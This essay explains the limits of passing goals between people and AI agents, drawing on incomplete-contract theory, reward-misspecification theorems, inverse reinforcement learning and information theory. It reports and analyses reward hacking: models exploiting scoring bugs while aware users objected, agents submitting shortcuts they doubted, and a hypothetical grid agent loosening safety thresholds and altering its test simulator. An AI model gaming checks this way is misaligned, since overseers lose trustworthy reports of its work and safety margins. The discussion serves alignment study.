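# Passing a goal from one system to another: the limits, and the part played by the receiver's interpretation

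## What it means to pass a goal from one system to another

Passing on a goal means getting another person or machine to pursue something one wants. Managers do it with staff, governments with agencies and engineers with the systems they train. AI agents, programs that use a language model to search, write messages and spend money on someone's behalf, now do it with one another. The person or system with the goal is called the principal, or sender, and the one that takes it on is the receiver. Economists have long studied this arrangement, mostly by asking how a principal can motivate a worker whose interests differ from hers. A more basic difficulty is that a principal cannot place a goal directly in another mind or machine. She can only send something that stands for it, such as an instruction, a reward, some examples or a correction, and the receiver has to infer the goal from that. How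 much of the goal can survive, and how much of the loss depends on the receiver's interpretation?

### From intention to action

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a goal as a summary of what someone is trying to achieve, and they divide delegation into three tasks. The principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the receiver, and the receiver turns it into actions. Any one of these tasks can fail even if the other two succeed. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", and the phone calls his boss instead. The man knew whom he wanted to call and the phone placed the call correctly, so the failure was in conveying the goal.

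The intended goal is what the principal wants, including anything she never said. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that a person's desires, values and intentions can differ, so what she wants is open to argument. The specification is whatever she sends to convey the goal. The received goal is what the receiver reconstructs from the specification using its own knowledge, and the receiver acts on that goal.

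These steps overlap in practice, as Korinek and Balwit acknowledge. A system that infers a person's goal from her behavior helps determine the goal while receiving it. People also learn what they want by getting the wrong result.

### A venue for 40 people

Suppose an organiser tells an AI agent to book "a quiet venue for 40 people under £2,000". Even the two numbers need interpretation, because £2,000 may or may not include tax and catering, and a room that holds 40 people standing may seat only 25. "Quiet" needs much more. It could mean no music, no traffic, no wedding next door, or a room where people can talk in confidence. The organiser also hasn't mentioned cancellation terms or wheelchair access, but she would be annoyed if the agent ignored either.

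*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete instructions, divides a specification into the goal (the result wanted), the context (the inputs and surroundings that the work requires) and the constraints (what the agent may and may not do). Within each, it separates ambiguous information, like "quiet", from missing information, like the cancellation terms. Without the constraints, agents still completed 77.5% of runs, about the same as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the missing constraints. Such a run can look like a success to the principal. The organiser would see a confirmed booking and learn only later that it was non-refundable.

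In some cases the agents may have had no way to learn the rule, so that result does not show that they read badly. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses the opposite sort of test, in which the user leaves a requirement unsaid but the agent can discover it by looking around. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean active projects or files without a backup, and the agent can check for both. Likewise, if the guest list mentions a wheelchair user, a careful agent can work out that the organiser needs an accessible venue. If no record mentions one, the agent can only ask, guess or choose an accessible venue as a precaution.

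The agent might then pass the search for rooms to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that it calls on. The handoff, the short text with which one agent passes a task to another, might read "Find rooms, capacity 40, max £2,000, low noise." Changing "quiet" to "low noise" removes the possible meaning of "suitable for confidential talk", and the handoff leaves out the guest list. The sub-agent's principal is the first agent, and the sub-agent can act on the organiser's wishes only as far as the handoff conveys them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that small mismatches of intent can spread quickly down such chains. They borrow from management theory the idea that staff carry out orders within a certain range without thinking about them, and they expect the same of an agent that complies with any request that does not trigger a safety rule.

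### What "intact" could mean

Whether a goal has been passed on intact depends on the requirement used. The strictest requirement is that the receiver ends up with the same goal. If the goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, the receiver's function must equal the principal's, except that all the numbers may be multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added, since neither changes any preference. A looser requirement is that the receiver makes the choices the principal would want in every possible situation, regardless of how it arrives at them. The loosest is that the receiver does nearly as well as it could have, by the principal's standards, in the situations that actually arise.

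The measure for the loosest demand is regret: how much worse, by the intended goal, the receiver's action is than the best available action. If U is the intended utility function and a is the action the receiver takes, then

$$\text{regret}(a) = \max_b U(b) - U(a)$$

where b ranges over all the available actions. Say the organiser would rate a library's meeting room at 10, a room above a pub at 8 and a hotel suite beside a ballroom at 3. An agent that books the pub has a regret of 2. An agent that books the library has a regret of zero, even if it picked the library because it came first in the alphabet and has no notion of quiet at all.

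In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically how much these demands differ. They studied systems that infer a reward function (a numerical score for each step of a task) from demonstrations or comparisons, and asked which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited evidence. Perfect demonstrations in one environment fit a large family of reward functions, because all of them make the same behaviour best. This ambiguity is harmless if the receiver only has to act well in that environment. Choices between gambles reveal more, because they determine the utility of outcomes except for its scale, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. So if "every possible situation" includes every possible gamble, requiring the same choices is nearly equivalent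 to requiring the same goal.

Two receivers with different goals can behave alike until the environment changes. Imagine that filling in a venue's web form produces a firm booking half the time and a provisional hold the other half. One receiver values a firm booking at 10 and a hold at 0, and another values them the other way round. Both value filling in the form at 5, so watching them use it cannot tell them apart. If the venue then changes its form so that it produces only holds, filling it in is worth 0 to the first receiver and 10 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds of the outcomes differ between training and use, a reward function that fits the training perfectly can assign an action any expected reward. The proof requires that rewards may depend on how an action turns out as well as on the action itself, which is true of most goals people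 care about.

The claims that no sentence can fully convey a goal and that people delegate successfully every day may therefore both be true, because successful delegation in this sense means low regret in familiar situations, not identical goals. The difference matters when a receiver with a good record meets a situation that nobody had in mind when the principal sent the specification.

### Limits for every receiver and losses for this one

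Suppose two organisers send the same sentence about a quiet venue, but only one has a guest who uses a wheelchair. No receiver, however capable, can tell from the sentence alone which organiser it is working for. This is a receiver-independent limit, meaning a limit on transfer that holds for every possible receiver. How much it matters again depends on what "intact" means. The agent cannot recover the goal, but it can book a step-free room that suits both organisers, if there is one under £2,000.

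A receiver-dependent loss is a gap between the intended and the received goal that would not have occurred with another receiver given the same specification. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication concerns how accurately a receiver can recover a signal. As *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes, it leaves open whether the receiver has reconstructed the meaning, so it does not cover receiver-dependent losses. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) gives a formal example in which a receiver whose vocabulary does not cover the core of the sender's message cannot recover everything the message implies, even over a noiseless channel. The designer has to supply the missing vocabulary, because longer messages and better coding cannot make up for it.

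One way to tell whether information was lost in the message or by the receiver is to keep the message fixed and change the receiver. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, gave eight language models the same set of messages about the next step in a coding task. Each model had to identify the right item to work on and the right type of action. The best model got both right 73.1% of the time and the worst 3.6%. Since the messages were identical, that spread must come from the receivers. The 27% that even the best model got wrong is harder to explain, because the messages may have lacked something or all eight models may have missed what was there. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) shows that information lost on the way and information discarded by the receiver's own interface can do equal damage to performance, but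 they need different repairs.

How a receiver interprets a message depends largely on its prior and its ontology. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible goals or facts before the message arrives. An agent that has mostly booked training days will start with a different guess about what "quiet" means than one that has mostly booked poetry readings. Its ontology is the set of categories in which it describes the world. An agent that knows venues only through a database that records "music: yes/no" has no category for "quiet", however well it guesses what the organiser wants.

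### Understanding a goal and adopting it

A receiver can also reconstruct the goal correctly and not pursue it. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines adopting a goal as having it because, and for as long as, another agent has it. So if the organiser calls off her event, an agent that has adopted her goal stops looking for rooms.

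There is evidence that AI systems can understand a goal without adopting it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them, and they showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports something similar for newer agents, which took an optional shortcut on machine-learning tasks in a little over half of all runs. For six of the seven agents, a language-model judge found signs of awareness in at least 88.4% of the runs in which the agent cheated.

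However, "awareness" in that figure covers different attitudes to the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cheating runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. An agent may know that it has taken a shortcut and believe that shortcuts are allowed. The clearest cases of understanding a goal without adopting it are runs in which the agent doubts the result but submits it anyway, and these were a minority for both models.

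A wrong action doesn't by itself show that the receiver failed to adopt the goal. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the weakest model identified the right item 61% of the time, but when it did, it chose the right type of action in only about 5% of cases. Sometimes it read a file that the task required it to edit, which looks more like a failure to act on the message than a refusal of the goal. Departing from a request can even be a sign of fuller adoption. Falcone and Castelfranchi rank help from the literal to the "hyper-critical", where the helper sets the request aside to serve an interest the client had overlooked. An agent that holds off booking because half the guests are abroad that week would be giving hyper-critical help. The organiser might still object, even though the agent had understood her.

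AI safety researchers use a narrower term, outer alignment, for the match between the objective that designers give an AI system and what the designers want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three specifications: the ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they write down, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. In these terms, outer alignment is the match between the ideal and design specifications. In a well-known failure, a system playing a boat-racing game circled a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, and never finished the race. The fault lay in the objective, which rewarded this behaviour. A transfer can also fail when outer alignment is perfect, if the system misreads a good specification or learns to pursue something else.

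### Four views

Some argue that a specification always leaves out part of the intended goal, whichever system receives it, because a finite message cannot cover every situation that could arise, much as contracts leave some contingencies uncovered.

Others hold that words, rewards and examples don't determine a goal until a receiver interprets them, and that different receivers will get different goals from the same specification. On this view, adding detail doesn't remove the need for interpretation, because the receiver has to interpret the detail too.

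On a more hopeful view, a few words can specify a complex goal if the principal and receiver already have much the same concepts. The organiser then doesn't need to define "quiet" for an agent that knows what quiet is.

Checking results may also be enough, even if the two sides don't understand each other. A principal who can tell whether things are moving towards her goal, an ability called sensing, can keep correcting or replacing the receiver until they are. How the receiver interprets the goal then makes no difference to her.

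## The case that no finite specification carries a whole goal

Lawyers and economists met this problem long before anyone tried to give goals to machines. Their ideal is a complete contingent contract, which sets out what a worker will receive for every action in every state of the world. An employer who could write one would get exactly the behaviour she wanted, even from a worker who didn't care about her interests, but in practice nobody can. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a reward function, for much the same reasons.

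### Why contracts leave gaps

Some gaps exist because the parties can't foresee everything that might happen. Others exist because writing a clause for a remote possibility may cost more than the clause is worth. The parties may also leave out a clause that depends on something a court can't verify, such as whether a waiter was cheerful, because it would only invite disputes. They may leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge decide once the facts are known. Sometimes one side doesn't mention a contingency because raising it would reveal private information.

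Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. In a longer version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They find a parallel in AI for each kind of gap. Like people writing contracts, designers overlook circumstances, save on engineering, and plan to revise the reward later. A reward that no known technique can get a system to learn corresponds to a contract clause that can't be verified. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

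Contracts still work because much that isn't written in them fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a well-known example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no clause about vases, would walk around it. Her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she broke the vase, her employer might dock her pay or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel guilty or foolish. If the matter went to court, a judge would read a term about the vase into the contract. It usually doesn't get that far, because both sides already know what the community would think.

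A list of norms would not be enough for the robot, in their view, because the right answer depends so much on context. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, so that the vase doesn't matter. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it will hurt their chances of recovery. Writing down every such case would be as hopeless as writing the complete contract.

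Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI receiver lacks the hired worker's ability to predict what a community would condemn, and also lacks a motive to act on that prediction. In people, the motive comes from outside penalties and from shame and guilt. Language models have since acquired much of the ability to predict, but whether they have the motive is still in doubt, because METR caught models exploiting scoring bugs.

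Economists also know that workers tend to neglect whatever a contract omits. If a principal can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives on those tasks draw effort away from the rest. The principal can therefore do better by making those incentives weaker.

### What happens to the parts left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that matters to the principal, and her utility U rises with every one of them. She can include only J of the attributes in the reward, where J < L. Because resources are scarce, only states that satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. Each attribute i has a minimum value b<sub>i</sub>. The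 receiver changes the world gradually to make the specified reward as high as possible.

Suppose that the reward is continuous and rises with each of the J attributes it covers, and that the world settles at some final state s\*. Then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the reward omits.}$$

The world cannot settle while an omitted attribute is above its floor, because the receiver could still score higher by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that is in the reward.

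A three-attribute case shows how this can hurt. Say the organiser buys a venue and puts an agent in charge of it. She cares about the food (x), the décor (y) and the goodwill of the neighbours (z), and her utility is

$$U = 3 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y} - 2^{-z}$$

so each extra unit of anything is worth half as much to her as the one before. The constraint is x + y + z ≤ 6. The agent can convert goodwill into food and décor by letting the room for loud parties and spending the proceeds. Its reward covers only food and décor, and equals 2 − 2<sup>−x</sup> − 2<sup>−y</sup>.

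| State | Food | Décor | Goodwill | Specified reward | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Partway | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| End, if goodwill has a floor of 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| End, if the floor is −2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.88 | −1.13 |
| End, if the floor is −4 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 1.94 | −13.06 |

At first the agent helps her, because she had more goodwill than she needed and rather poor food. After the second row, it gives up more than it gains. If the neighbours can become hostile (negative z), the loss soon far outweighs everything else. Lowering the floor from 0 to −4 adds 0.19 to the reward and takes almost 15 from her utility.

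Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising the reward will eventually bring her utility down to u or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of the kind described, whatever method the receiver uses to optimise it. The theorem requires that, for every u, the feasible states that give her at least u form a closed and bounded set, which depends on both her preferences and the resources. Roughly, this means that any change to the world, if taken far enough, must become either impossible or unacceptable.

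Leaving an attribute out of the reward is not enough to make its collapse a disaster. The principal must also value the attribute more as it gets scarcer, and it must have a long way to fall. If the organiser's utility were simply x + y + z, she would always be willing to trade goodwill for food one for one. Goodwill would still sink to its floor, but her utility would be 6 in every row of the table.

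Many real goals seem to be like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the reward includes, the system eventually leaves the designers worse off than when it started.

### The remedies and a stronger theorem

They also prove that several changes to the set-up help. If the receiver can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, every gain in reward is also a gain in utility. An agent that found the venue with no food and a décor of 2 could even them out at 1 each without affecting the neighbours' goodwill. But the receiver must then leave many things unchanged without having been given a list of them.

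Another remedy is for the principal to keep changing the reward, but this works only with some receivers. One that might destroy a great deal of goodwill for a tiny gain in food is best switched off at once. If the receiver wastes nothing, whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another that the reward covers. In that case, a reward built from the J attributes that currently matter most to the principal, per unit of resource, guarantees an improvement as long as the world stays close to where it was. At the start, the organiser should choose food and décor. When all three attributes stand at 2, they matter equally and the guarantee no longer holds. She has to step in at about that point, so the receiver must not change things faster than she can react.

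Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step the principal rewards only the attributes that matter most and least to her, the receiver keeps the others unchanged, and the process converges on the best available state. This convergence assumes that her utility is concave and the constraint convex, roughly meaning that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and is harder to achieve. The principal doesn't complete the specification in any of these cases. She either stops the receiver from exploiting the gaps or keeps sending instructions, which she can do well only if she knows which attributes matter most to her at each moment.

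Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a bolder claim without dividing the world into attributes. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the outcomes produced by two robots. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. They prove that, under their conditions, a capable enough receiver will end up below the threshold unless the objective carries far more information about the principal's wishes than a designer could supply.

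One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch either fault after seeing it, but she couldn't list all such faults in advance.

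The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so a receiver learns nothing about one blackout from how bad another would be. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second version, in which the receiver generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups. They argue that this generalisation won't help much if similar outcomes are about equally easy to bring about. But a person who hears that a blackout in Leeds would be terrible can infer a lot about a blackout in York, and something about a gas leak. The theorem covers receivers that can't make such inferences, and it is unclear how much of it holds for receivers that can.

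They propose remedies similar to the earlier ones. The principal can update the objective as events unfold, or limit how hard the receiver optimises. With the right limit, the receiver can do better than acting at random even if its objective conveys very little. They also leave open how far the danger extends to systems whose parameters are fixed after training, because such systems don't explicitly maximise an objective in use.

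### Reading a goal from behaviour

If the principal can't write her goal down, the receiver could try to infer it from her choices, which reflect everything she cares about, including things she would never think to mention. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to work backwards from what someone does to the reward they are pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine that reward if the person may be irrational.

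They divide a person into two parts, her reward function R and her planner p. The planner is whatever turns that reward into action, including her skill, biases and errors. Together these produce her policy π, the action she takes in each situation, so p(R) = π. The receiver sees π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the organiser always books the library. She may like quiet and be good at getting it. She may loathe quiet and reliably pick whatever she will enjoy least. Or her wishes may play no part, and she would book the library whatever she wanted. These explanations fit equally well, and the algebra is short. For any planner p, define a perverse planner −p that does for each reward what p would do for its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

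$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the perverse planner with the opposite reward behaves exactly as the original did. The indifferent planner returns π whatever reward it receives. It follows that every possible reward function is compatible with what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the receiver already knows the organiser's entire policy. It can predict what she would do in any situation, so more observation won't help. Moving her to a new environment won't help either, because the perverse organiser with reversed tastes would act there just as the sensible one would. Drawing on an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the receiver does, some reward function would give it at least half the greatest possible regret.

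Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations would not lead the receiver to a person's real goal. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward generates her behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The indifferent explanation is almost that short, because it consists of the behaviour plus a note that her wishes make no difference. An equally short one makes her perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else. A preference for simplicity therefore favours explanations that nobody would accept. It also can't distinguish her real goal from its exact opposite, because turning the true explanation into its perverse twin takes only two minus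 signs.

The true explanation is probably much longer, because it must describe her biases precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since it is always possible to invent one in which the true explanation is a single character.

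They say the receiver needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation alone. People read one another's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

Such assumptions are easy to overlook. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She stays in. She might want the money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, one could inspect whether it was calculating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only by trusting that the variable labelled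 "cards" stands for the cards. One could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. That would satisfy most observers, because they already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

### When the person is rational

Rationality would not remove all the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have learned about this case, and part of the difficulty is a matter of counting. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each. Her behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions must add up to 1 in every situation. There are 30 rewards to find. If r is one reward function that fits, so is

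$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

for any function h, where s is the current situation, s′ the next one, p the probability of getting there by action a, and β the weight she gives to the future. In effect, each situation has an arbitrary bonus h, which she collects on arriving and hands back on leaving, so no plan gains on any other. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same result and points out that it holds however rich the data are. The bonuses cancel only while p stays the same, so this ambiguity, like the one Skalse and colleagues described, begins to matter once the odds change.

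If the person is rational, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's irrational one, the receiver can watch her in two environments that work differently enough, which fixes her rewards except for a constant. Or it can fill in the 10 missing numbers by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. Rawat and Rust warn that with a wrong anchor, the model still fits her behaviour perfectly but gets her rewards wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes a similar danger in assuming rationality. If she doesn't decide in the way the method assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers.

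Her beliefs complicate matters further. An organiser who always books the library may prefer it, or she may wrongly think the town hall is never free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, and examines what range of actions an observer should expect when behaviour only partly reveals that model. Knowing the goal makes beliefs easier to infer. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis servers believed about their chances by assuming they wanted to win.

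Some researchers have settled for less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that would lead a player to respond to the other player in nearly the same way as the true reward would. Even with this weaker goal, in some games the learner can't make its error arbitrarily small, whichever policy it watches the player respond to.

### What a well-informed receiver can recover

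These results are about what a message or a record of behaviour contains on its own. The hired worker and the robot had the same incomplete terms, but only the robot broke the vase, so incompleteness alone can't explain the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the receiver's only connection to the principal's utility is through the reward. A human manager who knew how much most people dislike a feud with the neighbours wouldn't ruin relations with them for a fifth unit of décor, whatever her bonus depended on. A machine could in principle do the same by treating the reward as evidence of what the principal wants, which is the idea behind assistance games.

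There is a similar way round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system on many examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learned to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The method doesn't assume that people act rationally, or in any other particular way. The researchers prove that, with enough data, it does as well as any method could given the same behaviour. In tests it came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. If the training examples included people who always reach for the wrong object, such a system could learn what they wanted.

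This works only if the people the system meets later behave like those in the training examples, and if somebody knows the rewards in those examples. Whoever provides the rewards has already decided what those people wanted, and that decision rests on normative assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that, when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

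In practice, an approximate answer is often good enough. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. Many other reward functions would no doubt have fitted those trips, but on familiar roads it hardly matters which one the system found.

Someone who holds that every specification is incomplete could answer that background knowledge is also a kind of specification. Labelled examples, court judgments and the books that language models learn from together form a very long message from a great many senders. This is a fair point, but it reduces the view to the much weaker claim that a goal takes more information than one instruction contains, which hardly anyone would deny. There is good support for the claim that a single principal's message will nearly always fall short of her goal,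 but the theorems don't show that every receiver must therefore fail her.

Background knowledge is most useful when the principal is like other people. A receiver can use it to infer that someone who buys a venue probably wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours. But if a particular buyer has been feuding with her neighbours for years and would be glad to drive them out, the receiver can't infer that from general knowledge, and it will keep the noise down unless she mentions the feud.

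## How many bits and messages a goal requires

How much a principal needs to say depends on how many goals she might have and how far the receiver has already narrowed them down. Information theory measures both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one goal from 1,024.

### The smallest possible error

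Suppose the principal has one of K equally likely goals, and the receiver gets I bits of information about which it is. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts a lower limit on the receiver's chance of choosing the wrong one:

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{I+1}{\log_2 K}$$

The receiver begins with log<sub>2</sub> K bits of uncertainty and has log<sub>2</sub> K − I left after the message. Suppose someone then tells it whether its best guess is right, which is worth at most one bit. No uncertainty remains if the guess is right, and at most log<sub>2</sub> K bits remain if it is wrong. The uncertainty left after the message therefore can't exceed 1 + P(error) × log<sub>2</sub> K, and rearranging this gives the inequality.

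With 20 bits of possible goals, K is a little over a million. A receiver that gets 10 bits of feedback will be wrong at least 45% of the time, because 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. If the feedback is ten yes-or-no answers, the receiver will be wrong about 99.9% of the time, because the 1,024 possible sets of answers let it be right about at most 1,024 of the million goals. The inequality gives a much lower minimum because it also covers other arrangements, such as a line that delivers the whole goal half the time and nothing the other half. That line also carries 10 bits on average, but the receiver is wrong only about half the time.

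This limit applies to every receiver, however skilled at interpretation. But it assumes the goals are equally likely, and it treats all wrong guesses alike. If the organiser wanted the library, an agent that books the room above the pub counts as just as wrong as one that books the suite beside the ballroom.

### What human feedback can carry

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) applies Fano's inequality to training AI systems on people's judgements of what they do. What a person wants shapes her judgement of a case, which shapes her feedback. Each step can lose information, and no later step can restore it. Cao calls the limits on how much information the two steps can carry cognitive capacity and articulation capacity. In each context, the feedback can carry no more than the smaller of the two, and C is the average of that smaller capacity over all contexts.

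To get from errors to harm, let w be the least the person loses, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the system acts on the wrong goal. In bits, Cao's result is then

$$\text{average loss} \ge w\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 K}\right)$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Ticking one of two boxes conveys at most one bit, however carefully the person has thought. If there are 20 bits of possible goals and every mistake is a total loss (w = 1), her average loss from a system that relies on one tick is at least 0.9. Feedback that carries 10 bits brings the floor down to 0.45. For an average loss of 0.1 to be possible at all, the feedback has to carry at least 17 bits.

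Collecting more data doesn't lower this floor, because in Cao's model what a person wants is new each time she judges an answer. Earlier judgements can teach the system how people tend to express themselves, but the floor already assumes a system that interprets feedback perfectly. Even that system can learn what she wants in a given case only from the feedback on that case.

If the principal instead kept the same goal and went on giving feedback about it, two rounds of 10 bits could identify a 20-bit goal, provided the second round didn't repeat information from the first. So the floor applies to wishes that vary from case to case, and it is much less of a problem for a stable goal that someone has time to explain.

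Cao also assumes that each possible action suits at most one of the K goals. The step-free room breaks this assumption because it suited both organisers. Where such compromises exist, a system can do well without learning which goal it is serving. The context must also give no hint of the goal, so the floor doesn't apply to an agent that can read the guest list. Cao accepts that the link between goals and actions needs checking for each task.

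The same capacity appears in a second part of the theory, on how well a system's measured performance predicts its real performance. Cao suggests that a heavily trained system eventually learns all that the feedback reveals about people's wishes and then starts to fit the feedback's quirks, such as raters' liking for agreement. This would help explain why models flatter users and exploit their rewards. It remains a suggestion because Cao leaves measuring the capacities to future work, and without those measurements the theory can't predict when a system would start to fit the quirks.

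### The price of an unexpected goal

Real goals are seldom equally likely. Suppose the agent that runs the venue gives a probability of 1/4 to the goal of staying on good terms with the neighbours and 1/1,024 to the goal of driving them out. The most efficient code for these beliefs gives short messages to likely goals and long ones to unlikely goals. A goal with probability p costs

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

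so the friendly buyer needs 2 bits and the feuding buyer needs 10. An agent that mostly worked for people in disputes might give the feud a probability of 1/4, and the same buyer could then explain herself in 2 bits. The cost depends on the goal and the receiver together.

When a receiver's prior doesn't match its clients, some of them have to send more bits than they would with an accurate prior. If a quarter of the first agent's clients were feuding with their neighbours, each feuding client would need 8 more bits than with an agent that knew this. The average number of bits needed when the prior is accurate is called the entropy, written H. For K equally likely goals, H is log<sub>2</sub> K, which gives the 20 bits in the earlier examples.

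All this assumes that the principal knows the receiver's prior and can choose her words to fit it, but usually she has only a rough idea of it. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, calculate how many extra bits this uncertainty requires. They assume that her probability for each goal differs from the receiver's by at most a factor of α in either direction. An earlier method by Juba and colleagues then needs at most H + 2 log<sub>2</sub> α + 2 bits on average, where H is the entropy of her distribution.

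The method uses a shared dictionary that lists an endless random string of bits for every possible goal. The principal sends bits from the start of her goal's string until every other goal whose string starts with those bits is, by her estimate, more than α<sup>2</sup> times less likely than hers. The receiver may think her goal α times less likely than she does, and some other goal α times more likely, but will still find hers the most likely goal that fits the message. People do much the same when they keep adding details until no plausible misunderstanding is left, and Juba and colleagues meant the method partly as a model of ordinary language.

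If α is 1,024, a principal who doesn't know the receiver needs about 20 extra bits, as many as it takes to name one goal out of a million. Braverman and Juba prove that when α is large, no method that always works can do much better in the worst case. If the principal accepts one misunderstanding in 16, she needs only 15 extra bits. If the receiver can reply to tell her when to stop, she needs at most roughly log<sub>2</sub> α extra bits, or 10 here, because she no longer has to write one message that would work for every receiver she might be dealing with.

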